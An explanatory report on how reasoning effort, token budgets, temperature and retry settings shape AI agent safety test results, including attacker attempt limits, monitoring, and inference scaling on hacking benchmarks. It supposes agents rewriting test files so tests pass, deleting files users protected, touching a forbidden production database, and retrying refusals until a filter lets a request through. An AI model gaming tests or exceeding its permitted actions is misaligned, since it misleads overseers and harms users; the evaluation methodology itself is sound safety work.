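# How reasoning budget and sampling settings change what AI agent safety tests find

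## What the settings are and how they enter an agent test

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a command line or a web browser and reading the results until it stops. Safety testers give agents tasks to learn whether the agents could do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network, and how often they cause harm or break rules while doing ordinary work. Companies and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) run these tests before a model is released.

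Whoever runs a test also has to choose a few settings that have little to do with the task: how much the model thinks, how much text it may process, how randomly it chooses words, and how many tries it gets. Each setting acts at a particular point in the loop.

### One run, step by step

A run is one attempt at a task, from the first prompt to the end. Some papers call it a "trajectory", or an "epoch" when they count repeats.

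The prompt contains the model's instructions and lists its tools. The model answers in text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *How tool use works*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, explains that the model never runs anything on its own. It writes a structured request, and ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and puts the output back into the conversation. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines a run as a sequence of turns. On each turn, the harness sends the model the context so far, the model returns its reasoning, a visible reply and any tool calls, and the harness appends the results for the next turn.

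A worked example in Anthropic's *agent loop* takes four turns. The prompt asks the agent to fix the failing tests of a program file. On turn one the agent runs the tests, and three fail. On turn two it reads the program file and the test file. On turn three it edits the program and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On turn four it reports that the bug is gone without calling a tool, which ends the loop.

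A run can also end when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit. Models sometimes stop calling tools by accident, so the agent in UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, part of the institute's testing software Inspect, has to call a special "submit" tool when it has an answer. If it stops calling tools before then, the harness tells it to continue or submit. In the hacking tasks that *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes, a run ended when the agent submitted the right answer, when the conversation exceeded the model's context window, or when the agent had used 2.5 million tokens.

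In this loop, temperature, top-p and top-k affect every token. Reasoning effort affects every turn and, through the turns, the length of the run. The token budget applies to the whole run. Retries apply when the agent submits an answer, and best-of-n sets the number of runs.

### Reasoning effort

Reasoning effort is a setting, with levels usually named from low to max, for how much a model thinks before it answers. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though each model accepts only some of them. The model thinks by producing reasoning tokens before its visible answer and, in recent models, between tool calls. The tester cannot read these tokens, but they take up space in the context window and OpenAI bills for them. One response may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

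With some models the setting affects much more than thinking. Anthropic's *Effort* describes a level that applies to every token of a response, including tool calls, so at low effort Claude makes fewer calls and combines several operations into one. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, effort also changes how many files the agent reads, how much it verifies and how far it goes before checking in with the user. At low effort it tends to ask for context that it could have found by spending more tokens. An automated test usually has no user to answer, so such a question may end the run or trigger a stock message telling the agent to continue.

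The effort setting influences how much a model thinks but does not fix the amount. Anthropic calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and at low effort Claude still thinks about a hard enough problem, but less than at higher effort. According to UK AISI's *Reasoning*, GPT-5.6 models treat the level as a ceiling and may do no reasoning on a prompt they judge easy, even at high effort. The same level name can also mean a different amount of thinking in different models. For example, Anthropic calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5.

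### Token budget

The token budget is the maximum number of tokens an agent may read and write in one run. The harness resends the whole conversation on every turn, so the model reads the same text repeatedly. Suppose the conversation starts at 5,000 tokens and each turn adds 5,000 more. After ten turns the transcript is 55,000 tokens long, but the model has read 275,000. A budget that counts re-read text therefore runs out several times sooner than one that counts only new text, and you can't tell from the budget figure alone which kind a tester used.

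Other limits are easy to confuse with this one. A cap on a single response ("max tokens" in most software) covers the thinking as well as the visible answer. OpenAI warns that a response can hit the cap before any visible text appears, and recommends leaving at least 25,000 tokens of room at first. A tester could mistake the resulting blank response for a refusal or a lack of skill. UK AISI's *Options* lists separate limits on tokens, messages, time and money for the whole run. Some Claude models also have a "task budget", which Anthropic describes as an advisory figure that helps the model pace itself, although Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning*, a guide to that company's agent software, presents it as a ceiling on the whole task. Anyone who needs a hard stop should set it in the harness.

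The context window, the most text a model can take in at once, is separate from all of these. When a long run fills it, some harnesses stop the run, and others replace the older turns with a summary. Anthropic cautions that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the summary. In a safety test, those instructions may include the rule that the tester is watching for the agent to break.

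### Temperature, top-p and top-k

Before each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Temperature, written T, is a number that sets how random the choice among them is. It enters through a formula in which a token's probability is proportional to exp(score/T):

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and the denominator sums over the whole vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to 1. With only two tokens, their probabilities at a given T depend only on the gap between their scores. If the gap is 2, the more likely token is exp(2/T) times as probable as the other.

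| Temperature | Odds for the likelier token | Chance of drawing it | Chance of drawing it 20 times running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 70% |
| 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 3.8 to 1 | 79% | 1% |

The last column covers twenty such choices in a row, each with the same gap, and shows why two runs with identical settings diverge. Each token the model samples becomes part of its input, so one unlikely word early on, such as the name of a different file, can change the rest of the run.

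At a temperature (T) of 1, the model's token probabilities are unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that raising T flattens them, and in the limit every token becomes equally likely. As T falls toward zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. Setting T to 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software that accepts this setting usually switches to greedy or near-greedy decoding, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in agents.

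Top-p and top-k remove unlikely tokens before the model samples one. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set, counting down from the most probable, whose probabilities together reach p. *The Token Not Taken* uses a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 those scores give probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. A top-k of 2 keeps the first two tokens. A top-p of 0.9 keeps three, because the first two reach only 84%. At T = 0.5 the leading token alone has 87%, so the same top-p keeps only two tokens, and top-k still keeps two. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) states that, in general, the top-p set grows with temperature and the top-k set does not. A tester who raises the temperature while using top-p therefore also increases the number of tokens the model can choose from.

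### Retries and separate attempts

A retry is an additional answer that the agent submits within the same run. In Inspect, the agent gets one attempt by default. If the tester allows three, the harness scores each submission, notifies the agent if it is wrong, and lets it continue with what it has already learned. UK AISI defends the feature as a fair model of some real work, since an engineer fixing a bug also gets several attempts and sees after each whether the tests pass. However, not every real setting would let the agent know that its answer was wrong.

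Best-of-n means making n separate attempts, each started from scratch, and counting the case as a success if any attempt succeeds. Published results include two related measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k separate runs solves a task. Attack success rate at N, which testers use for attacks on a model's safeguards, is the share of attack goals reached at least once within N attempts. All these figures rise with the number of attempts, often steeply.

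UK AISI sets the default number of runs per task to one and offers several ways to combine repeated runs into one score. If an agent succeeds in one run out of ten, averaging gives a score of 0.1, while taking the maximum gives 1.

"Best-of" and "retry" also have other meanings in the same software. Inspect's "best-of" option has the provider's server write several responses and return the one the model rated most probable, whether or not it is right. Testers can also sample several responses at a single step of the loop and have another model pick one. Neither method is what this report calls best-of-n. "Retry" may mean sending a request again after a connection error or after a refusal. UK AISI includes refusal retries because a borderline request may get through a filter on a second try. Refusal retries are useful when testing hacking skill, but they give misleading results when the test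 measures how often the model refuses.

### Whether it can happen and how often it does

A capability finding is a result about whether an agent can do something when properly set up. A misbehavior rate is the share of runs in which an agent does something harmful or forbidden.

The run with the failing tests can be used to test either capability or misbehavior. A capability tester asks whether the agent can repair the program, while a misbehavior tester might ask how often it rewrites the test file instead, so that the tests pass and the bug stays. Anthropic notes that a cap of two turns would stop the loop before the edit. The capability tester would then record a failure and the misbehavior tester a clean run, but both results would be misleading because the agent never got the chance to edit the program or the tests.

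The number of runs also affects capability findings and misbehavior rates differently. If one run in fifty succeeds, and the success is genuine, the agent can do the task despite the 49 failures. For a misbehavior rate, all fifty runs count equally, so one run with misbehavior gives a rate of 2%. More runs make the estimate of a rate steadier without systematically raising or lowering it, while a capability finding can only change from "not seen" to "seen".

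The right effort setting is harder to determine. Capability testers mostly want it high, since their job includes elicitation, or getting a model to show the most it can do. In tests for misbehavior, the effect of higher effort is not obvious in advance, because more thinking might remind the agent of a rule or help it find a way around it.

These differences affect how far a result generalizes. An agent that succeeds at a task at weak settings has the capability, but one that fails may still have it. A misbehavior rate, whether high or low, may not hold at settings other than those tested.

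### How a setting becomes a hidden variable

A hidden variable here is something that changes a test's result but that a reader of the result cannot see. In an invented example, two teams test the same model on the same twenty tasks, each a break-in to a mock computer network. Team A uses low effort and one run per task. No run succeeds, and the team concludes that the model lacks the skill. Team B uses high effort and ten runs per task. The model gets into nine of the networks at least once, and the team concludes that it has the skill.

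Neither team made an error in its own terms. But if both teams write only "we tested the model on twenty intrusion tasks", their reports contradict each other and a reader can't tell why. Knowing the settings would only partly explain the difference. If 14 of Team B's 200 runs succeeded (7%), twenty runs at that rate would produce one or two successes on average, so Team A's zero could come from too few runs or from low effort. The teams differ in both respects, so their results cannot separate the two explanations. Separating them requires a settings sweep, which means repeating one test at several values of one setting with everything else held fixed.

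A test can run with a setting that nobody chose. If a test script leaves out effort, the provider's default applies, and defaults differ between models. UK AISI lists the default as medium for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, high for Claude Opus 5, and max for the Chinese model GLM-5.3. If the same script is moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, its effort level therefore drops from high to medium.

Software between the tester and the model may also translate the requested setting. Inspect sends "high", "xhigh" and "max" to Google's Gemini 3 models as the same level, so a sweep across those three values tests only one setting. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which takes a thinking budget in tokens, Inspect turns "low" into 4,096 tokens. Docker's agent software turns "low" into 2,048 tokens when it reaches Claude models of that kind through Amazon's cloud.

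The temperature a tester sets may not be applied. GPT-6 Astra does not accept the setting, and Inspect drops it with a warning. Anthropic requires a temperature of 1 while extended thinking is on, and Docker's software silently ignores any other value the tester has set. A team can therefore unknowingly report "temperature 0" for runs that used 1.

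## Deciding whose settings a test should copy

Teams A and B from the invented example ran the same tasks at different settings, and neither choice was wrong in itself. The right choice depends on what the team wants to claim. A safety claim is nearly always about some person, such as a customer whose files the agent might delete or a criminal who might use it to break into a network. The tester should therefore name the person whose use is at issue, list the settings that person can select, and run the test at those settings.

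Suppose a company wants to know how often its coding agent deletes files that the user told it to leave alone. An ordinary customer can pick an effort level but may never change the default, so the test should run at the default level and at the other levels that customers pick. If the company instead wants to know whether the same agent could get a criminal into a corporate network, one run at the default level would show very little, because the criminal can choose the highest effort, pay for a long run and start again after every failure.

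Customers use different settings, so their overall misbehavior rate is an average weighted by how many runs use each setting. If 80% of runs use medium effort and 20% use xhigh, and the agent misbehaves in 1% of medium runs and 4% of xhigh runs, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.6%. Testing only one level would give the wrong overall rate. The company that serves the model can count the share of runs at each level, but an outside tester without those shares should report the rate at each level instead of guessing the mix.

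When testing for a dangerous capability, the tester uses the strongest settings that the person at issue could choose, because someone who wants the dangerous result has every reason to choose them. There is no need to average results across settings.

### What each party can select

Open weights are a model's trained parameters, published by its maker so that anyone can run the model on their own machines. In the table, closed models are assumed to be available only through their makers' apps and APIs, the interfaces that developers' software uses to send requests.

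| Setting | User of a consumer app | Developer using the API | Holder of open weights | Well-funded attacker | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | A menu, if the app has one | Any level the model accepts | Any level the model accepts, plus their own cap on thinking | The highest level on offer anywhere | Usually the developer's choices |
| Extra-thinking mode | Depends on the plan | A switch on some models | Can build an equivalent | Buys it or builds it | Often forgotten |
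| Token budget for a run | The app decides | Their own choice, within the context window and their funds | Limited by hardware | Large | Their own choice, limited by cost |
| Temperature, top-p, top-k | Usually no control | No effect or an error on many reasoning models | Free choice | Free choice with open weights | Same as the party copied |
| Number of attempts | Plan limits | Price, account limits, monitoring | Hardware cost | Large | Limited by cost and time |
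| Further training | No | Only where the maker offers it | Yes | Yes with open weights | Mostly the maker's own staff |

A well-funded attacker has no separate kind of access and uses whichever of the other routes gives the most, so the attacker's column repeats the strongest entry from the columns to its left, with more money behind it. A tester may have less access than the person the test is meant to represent, and the result then understates what that person could do.

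The Claude app lets users choose an effort level and marks one level as the default for each model. Anthropic warns that higher effort uses up a plan's limits faster. A consumer who raises the effort therefore gets fewer attempts, so a test that combines maximum effort with hundreds of attempts doesn't match how any consumer uses the app.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes how to raise or lower reasoning effort partway through a conversation, and Anthropic offers the same control on its recent Claude models. Anthropic also suggests low effort for subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts for smaller jobs. One run of a real product can therefore mix several effort levels, and testing such a product at a single level measures something slightly different from what its customers use.

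Another setting controls whether the model can use its reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI makes this reasoning available by default in GPT-5.6 models, while earlier models receive only the reasoning from the current turn. The newer default works only if the developer's software keeps the earlier responses and makes them available again. If a test harness drops them, the agent being tested can use less of its earlier reasoning than the one customers have.

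Open weights remove most of these restrictions but leave some of the labels in place. Tinfoil, a company that hosts open-weight models, accepts only low, medium and high for OpenAI's gpt-oss models because their output format defines no other levels. Someone running a model locally can also control thinking directly. Docker's agent software lets local users set a number of thinking tokens or remove the limit, but it ignores the setting without warning with two of the programs that run local models.

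### The levels and defaults on offer

Model makers publish effort levels for each model. The entries below come from documentation current between September and November 2026, except those for the older GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Pro, which come from Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*. The Google entries come from Google's *Gemini thinking*.

| Maker | Model | Levels | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
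| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | none, low, medium, high | none |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Pro | high | high |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | low, medium, high | medium |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | low, medium, high | high |
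| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | minimal, low, medium, high | minimal |

"High" is the top effort level for the Gemini models and the third of five for the Claude models, so a tester who compares Gemini 3.1 Pro with Claude Opus 5 at high effort runs only Gemini at its maximum. That might be a fair comparison of what customers get by default, since high is the default for both, but it is a poor comparison of what an attacker could get.

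The default is also not always the level the maker recommends. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic sets the default at high but advises developers to start at xhigh for coding and agent work. Sonnet 5.5 also defaults to high, but Anthropic advises starting at medium for well-specified agent tasks. A tester who wants to copy a careful developer should therefore read the recommendations as well as the defaults.

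Testers have much less to decide about temperature, because developers can no longer change it on many recent models. OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from requests to its GPT-6 models unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't accept "none", so developers can't set their temperature. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do accept it, but developers have to turn off reasoning to set the temperature.

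Google has restricted sampling settings in steps. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 for Gemini 3 models, because lower values may cause looping or worse results. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, the service ignores any custom value for temperature, top-p or top-k, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. Schmalbach, a software developer, reports in a blog post that, according to Google's migration guide, future generations will return an error instead. An error is better for testers, because a request with an ignored setting looks exactly like one that worked. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove all three settings, along with the option to get several answers from one request. Gemini 3 and later models don't support that option, so developers have to send a separate request for each answer.

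Where a closed model refuses or ignores the temperature setting, every user runs at the temperature the maker has fixed, so the tester has no choice of temperature to copy. Developers can still choose the temperature on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at "none" effort, and on earlier Gemini 3 models, where Google only advises against changing it. A test that copies those developers should use the temperature they use. People who hold open weights can also choose any temperature, so it stays on the list of settings to copy when the test concerns them.

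### When the same label means different things

Mühlbacher (2026), in *Caution*, reports on FutureSearch, a company that evaluates web-research agents, running Claude Opus 4.6 at low effort. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, told the model to reason thoroughly, but the transcripts showed that it effectively ignored those instructions. Medium was the lowest effort level at which it followed the directions on when and how to do web research.

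According to Mühlbacher, OpenAI's and Google's settings mainly cap how much a model thinks, while Anthropic's also changes how much work the model does. If so, replacing Gemini 3 Pro at the low setting with Opus 4.6 at the low setting would give an agent that does less work as well as less thinking.

The evidence is one company's reading of its own transcripts, without a count of how often the model ignored the prompt. Anthropic's documentation supports the general point, with a warning that in long agent prompts, Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a search, stop early or skip a check. But the contrast with Google is weaker than Mühlbacher suggests. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* recommends the low thinking level for agent tasks that need fewer steps, and Google also advises lowering the level to cut unnecessary tool calls. So Google's setting also changes how much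 the agent does, though Anthropic's may change it more.

This matters for a misbehavior test because the rule being tested is often in the system prompt. Suppose the prompt forbids an agent to touch a production database, and the agent touches it at low effort. The agent may have a problem with that rule in particular, or it may be neglecting its instructions in general. Adding a harmless instruction to the prompt, such as a required format for the final answer, would help the tester tell the two apart. If the agent neglects both instructions, the problem is probably not specific to the safety rule. Either way, the violation counts towards the misbehavior rate for customers who use low effort, because they would still be exposed to it.

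The meaning of a label can also change between models from the same maker. Anthropic rates Sonnet 5 at medium as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high. Google built Gemini 3.8 Flash to take smaller steps, call tools repeatedly and verify its work on long tasks, and says it can use more tokens on those tasks as a result. An evaluator who tests two generations at "medium" may therefore be comparing different amounts of work.

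Counting tokens partly solves this problem. OpenAI and Google both return the number of thinking tokens with each response, so a tester can record how much a model thought at each level alongside the level's name. If two models used 3,000 and 30,000 thinking tokens per task at "high", readers would then see the tenfold difference. The comparison is still imperfect, since one model may need fewer tokens for the same quality of reasoning.

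### Defaults change with the model and the product

A report that lists only "default settings" is hard to interpret later because defaults change. Google says the default reasoning setting for Gemini 3.5 Flash is medium, "changed from high in Gemini 3 Flash Preview", because medium gives very good results on a wide range of tasks and is faster and cheaper. Batra (2026), who was reusing a test harness from an earlier Gemini comparison on 20 May 2026, lists the new default in *Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini Omni* among the changes developers would notice.

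OpenAI's change was larger. According to Microsoft, models before GPT-5.1 default to medium reasoning effort, and GPT-5.1 defaults to none, which switches reasoning off. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 default to medium again. If a tester ran the same script, with no effort setting, on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, only GPT-5.1 would run without reasoning. Its scores might then suggest a loss of ability, or a gain in safety, that came from the missing setting.

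A product's default settings can differ from the API's. All Things How, a technology site, reports that Anthropic raised the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its coding agent, to xhigh for paid plans on the day Opus 4.7 came out. The API default for that model was high, so anyone testing it through the API at the default was using one level less than many Claude Code customers. Anthropic set the default for the next model, Opus 4.8, to high everywhere, including Claude Code.

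In all of these cases the default changed when a new model arrived, and none shows a maker changing the default of a model already on sale. A result that names the exact model and effort level can still be interpreted after such a change, but it may no longer describe what customers use. Someone who never touches the effort menu in Claude Code gets the current default, so a test meant to copy that person needs to be rerun when the default changes.

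### Modes that go beyond the top effort level

Max effort is not always the most that a maker sells. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models also have a "pro" mode, which is separate from the effort setting. OpenAI says that pro mode performs more model work to improve reliability on difficult tasks and returns a single final answer. It charges for all the tokens involved at the model's standard rates. Developers can combine pro mode with any effort level the model accepts, but if they don't set one, GPT-5.6 uses medium in both modes. A tester who wants the highest setting for GPT-5.6 therefore has to turn on pro mode and also set effort to max.

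GPT-5.6 also has a multi-agent option, still in beta, in which one instance of the model coordinates several subagents working in parallel. OpenAI says this can improve performance on tasks that divide cleanly into independent parts. Some break-in tasks may divide that way, such as those where an agent has to examine many machines, so a capability tester should consider this option.

These modes make attempts harder to count. One pro response looks like a single answer but may contain as much work as several standard responses. If a tester runs each mode ten times, the pro runs may involve far more thinking. Recording the total tokens of each run shows how much of the difference between modes comes from token use.

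Readers of a safety report need to know whether the maker tested the model's stronger mode. Google sells extra thinking under the name Deep Think, and in 2025 it published a separate model card (a document on a model's uses, limits and tests) for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, so it is at least clear which version those results belong to. OpenAI's pro products used to have their own model names, such as GPT-5 Pro, which might prompt a reader to look for a separate assessment. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI tells developers to keep the same model name and turn on pro mode. A safety report on "GPT-5.6" could therefore cover only standard mode and still be correctly named. If a report doesn't state the mode as well as the effort level, readers shouldn't assume that its results extend to pro.

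### What limits an attacker's attempts

An attacker's chance of success usually grows with the number of attempts, so the tester has to decide how many to allow. Price, account limits and monitoring constrain an attacker targeting a closed model.

Price is often the weakest of the three. Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $0.75 per million tokens read and $3.75 per million written until the end of 2026, and twice that afterwards. A run that uses 2.5 million tokens, the budget in the hacking tasks described earlier, would cost about $1.90 if the agent only read and about $9.40 if it only wrote. Agents mostly re-read their own transcripts, so the true cost is closer to the lower figure. A thousand runs would cost between $1,900 and $9,400, which is a lot for a teenager but very little for a criminal group that expects a ransom. Stronger models cost more, but that may not matter to an attacker who needs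 only a few dozen runs.

Account limits and monitoring work differently, because they can end a series of attempts. While its GPT-5.6 models are writing, OpenAI runs programs called classifiers that check the output for misuse in hacking and biology and can pause a response for several seconds or block it. OpenAI also asks developers whose software serves many people to send a stable identifier for each end user, which lets it tell different people's requests apart when they come through a shared account.

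The risk of losing an account matters more than price. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt carries a 2% chance that the provider notices and closes the account. The attacker would get 50 attempts on average before losing it, and the chance of completing 100 attempts would be 0.98^100, or about 13%. Attackers get more attempts if they have several accounts or trigger the classifiers less often. A tester who runs 1,000 attempts on an account that the provider has agreed not to close is measuring the model alone. To draw conclusions about real attackers, the tester also needs an estimate of how many attempts they would get, which the provider is best placed to make.

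Open weights remove both of these limits. An attacker who runs the model on their own computers sends no requests to a provider, so nobody counts the attempts, reviews the text or closes an account. The attacker can also leave out any classifier. Only the cost of hardware and electricity remains, and a patient attacker can spread it over months. If the attacker rents the model from a hosting company, that company could in principle monitor its use, but the attacker can switch to another. A test of an open-weight model should therefore not count account limits or monitoring as protection, and its number of attempts should reflect what the attacker can afford.

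### Whether to test a stronger version than the one on sale

Some critics want safety tests to go beyond the strongest settings on sale. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies should also test versions trained specifically to perform a dangerous task, such as designing a novel bioweapon. These versions show how far someone could push the model, and the essay argues that companies underestimate the risk without them. It proposes intermediate improvements for companies that can't or won't go that far. When the essay was written, OpenAI was the only company that had committed to testing such versions, and its published reports left it unclear whether it was doing so. The essay appears to date from about 2025, so these details may be out of date.

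One commenter who worked on early tests for dangerous capabilities recalls saying in 2022 that such tests would be "worse than useless" if they never came to include extra training. The commenter recalls everyone agreeing that it would be added, and was sad to find almost three years later that it was still not standard practice. Presumably the worry was that people would rely on a reassuring result from a weak test.

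Another commenter objects that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist on its release day. Developers keep building better scaffolds (the software and prompts that help a model act as an agent), and these increasingly determine what it can do. The essay's author mostly accepts this, but replies that companies sometimes already have specialized versions for internal use and don't appear to test those either.

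I think the objection is correct, but it shows only that no test at release can permanently establish a model's ceiling. It isn't a reason to test at weaker settings than those available today. If anything, it's a reason to leave a margin above them and test again when better scaffolds appear.

How much the specially trained version matters depends on whose use the test is meant to copy. Anyone with the weights of an open-weight model can train it further, so the essay's proposal copies what an attacker can do. The maker can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them, so people will also be able to use them with scaffolds that appear two years later. If a model is closed and its maker doesn't sell further training, an outside attacker can't produce the specialized version without stealing the weights. Testing that version then provides a safety margin, but it may overstate what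 customers could do this year. The maker can also change a closed model's settings or withdraw it if a later test finds more capability.

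## Setting reasoning effort, token budget and retries in a capability test

A tester rarely knows how many tokens an attacker would use on a run, but can run the agent at one large budget and read from the logs how it would have done at every smaller one. If the success rate was still rising at the full budget, the agent can probably do more than the test found, so the score is only a lower bound.

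### Drawing the curve of success against tokens

The procedure has four steps.

1. Give each run far more tokens than the usual budget for that kind of task, and let the harness summarize old turns when the context window fills up, so that a full window doesn't end the run.
2. Log the token count at which each run first solves its task.
3. For every budget up to the cap, plot the share of runs that had succeeded by then, with the budget on a logarithmic scale.
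4. Measure how steeply the curve is still rising at the cap.

The formulas come from McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Let $s_i$ be the final score of run $i$, which is 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 if it didn't, and let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. The run's score at a budget of $t$ tokens is

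$$S_i(t) = s_i \, \mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A run that first solves its task after 7 million tokens therefore counts as 0 at every budget below 7 million and as 1 from there on. Averaging over all $N$ runs gives the curve:

$$S_{\text{agg}}(t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i S_i(t)$$

The slope at the cap compares the height of the curve there, $y(\text{cap})$, with its height at half the cap:

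$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Dividing the gain from the last doubling of tokens by $\log_{10} 2$, about 0.301, converts it into percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 runs within 5 million tokens and in 43 within the cap of 10 million. The slope is 3/0.301, or about 10 points. The tester should then report "at least 43%" and give the slope.

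McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flattening when its slope is below 1 point per tenfold increase in budget. This is a strict test, since the last doubling of the budget may add at most 0.3 points. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, two successes during that doubling add 0.4 points, so the curve counts as rising. With twelve tasks and five runs of each, one such success is enough. A tester with few runs should therefore also report how many successes the slope depends on.

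Using one long run to estimate results at smaller token budgets assumes that the agent would have acted the same way under a smaller cap. This assumption is reasonable if the agent doesn't know its budget. An agent that does know it, for instance through the advisory task budget that some Claude models accept, may pace itself differently, in which case the tester needs separate runs at each budget.

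### What larger budgets added on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, used this method on 12 models. The main experiment tested six of them, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks each: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The team added the institute's existing data on two hacking benchmarks, one with ten models and the other with five.

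The token count for each run included all the tokens the model read, wrote and used for reasoning. When the context passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced older turns with a summary. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the run ended if another model judged three or more answers in a row to be equivalent.

The main experiment had two feedback conditions, with five runs per task in each. Without feedback, the harness confirmed only that each answer had been saved, and the run continued until the tokens ran out or the agent began repeating itself. With feedback, the harness reported whether each answer was right, and the run ended at the first right answer. On the health benchmark, which gives partial credit, the feedback was the number of points the agent had scored.

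The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the usual published level to the study's cap. Where published budgets cover a range, the gain starts from the top of the range. The last column gives each gain in points per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 12 | 1M | 10M | +11.7 | 11.7 |
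| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64K | 5M | +11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3M | 10M | +1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software) | 100 | 16M | 30M | +0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 100 | 16K | 10M | +0.3 | 0.1 |
| Hacking exercises | 71 | – | 50M | – | – |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | 1 | – | 100M | – | – |

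Terminal-Bench scores rose more per tenfold increase in tokens than Humanity's Last Exam scores, and all six models were still improving at the cap. The total gain seems small because the cap was less than one and a half times the usual budget. SWE-Bench Pro scores were nearly flat. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, long before the cap.

The two large gains are uncertain. McFadyen and colleagues report uncertainties of ±11.0 points for FrontierMath and ±10.4 for Humanity's Last Exam. The study used only twelve FrontierMath tasks, which came from the public set, so newer models may have trained on some of them. The usual limit for Humanity's Last Exam counts only the tokens a model writes, while the study counted all tokens, so the starting point is approximate.

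The size of a gain also depends on where the comparison starts. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the institute's work on budgets, reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. That is compatible with the small gains in the table, which start from 7.3 million and 16 million tokens. Most of the improvement on these tasks comes below the largest budgets testers already use, and a tester who stops at 1 million tokens would miss it.

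Newer models usually gained more from large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two of its runs solved it. They estimate that the chance of a hacking exercise of average difficulty being within reach rose by 49 percentage points between the oldest and newest models tested, and that the chance rose by 63 points on FrontierMath. The newest models also needed only about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the hacking exercises they could solve. A budget that was ample for last year's model may therefore hide more of what this year's model can do, and a tester comparing the two should run both at the same large budget.

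Differences between models may explain some conflicting results on token budgets. A joint test by national institutes in 2026 found no gain beyond 1 million tokens, but it used weaker models. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, many models used to stop improving early because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes, and this began to change visibly in hacking tests from about November 2025.

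### Hacking tasks that need tens of millions of tokens

AISI worked with Irregular, an AI security company, to find out how much hacking agents gain from long runs. Each tested models released in November 2025 or earlier on some of its own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Success rose with budget for both older and newer models, but more for newer ones. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

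AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which would be about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens per run. The tester can't keep raising the budget until the score stops rising, and at some point has to report the score as a lower bound.

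At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 on easier tasks to nearly $100 on a few hard ones. At AISI's average, running each of 71 tasks five times would cost about $3,550 per model. A government institute or a large company can afford that, but a university group testing several models at several settings may not be able to.

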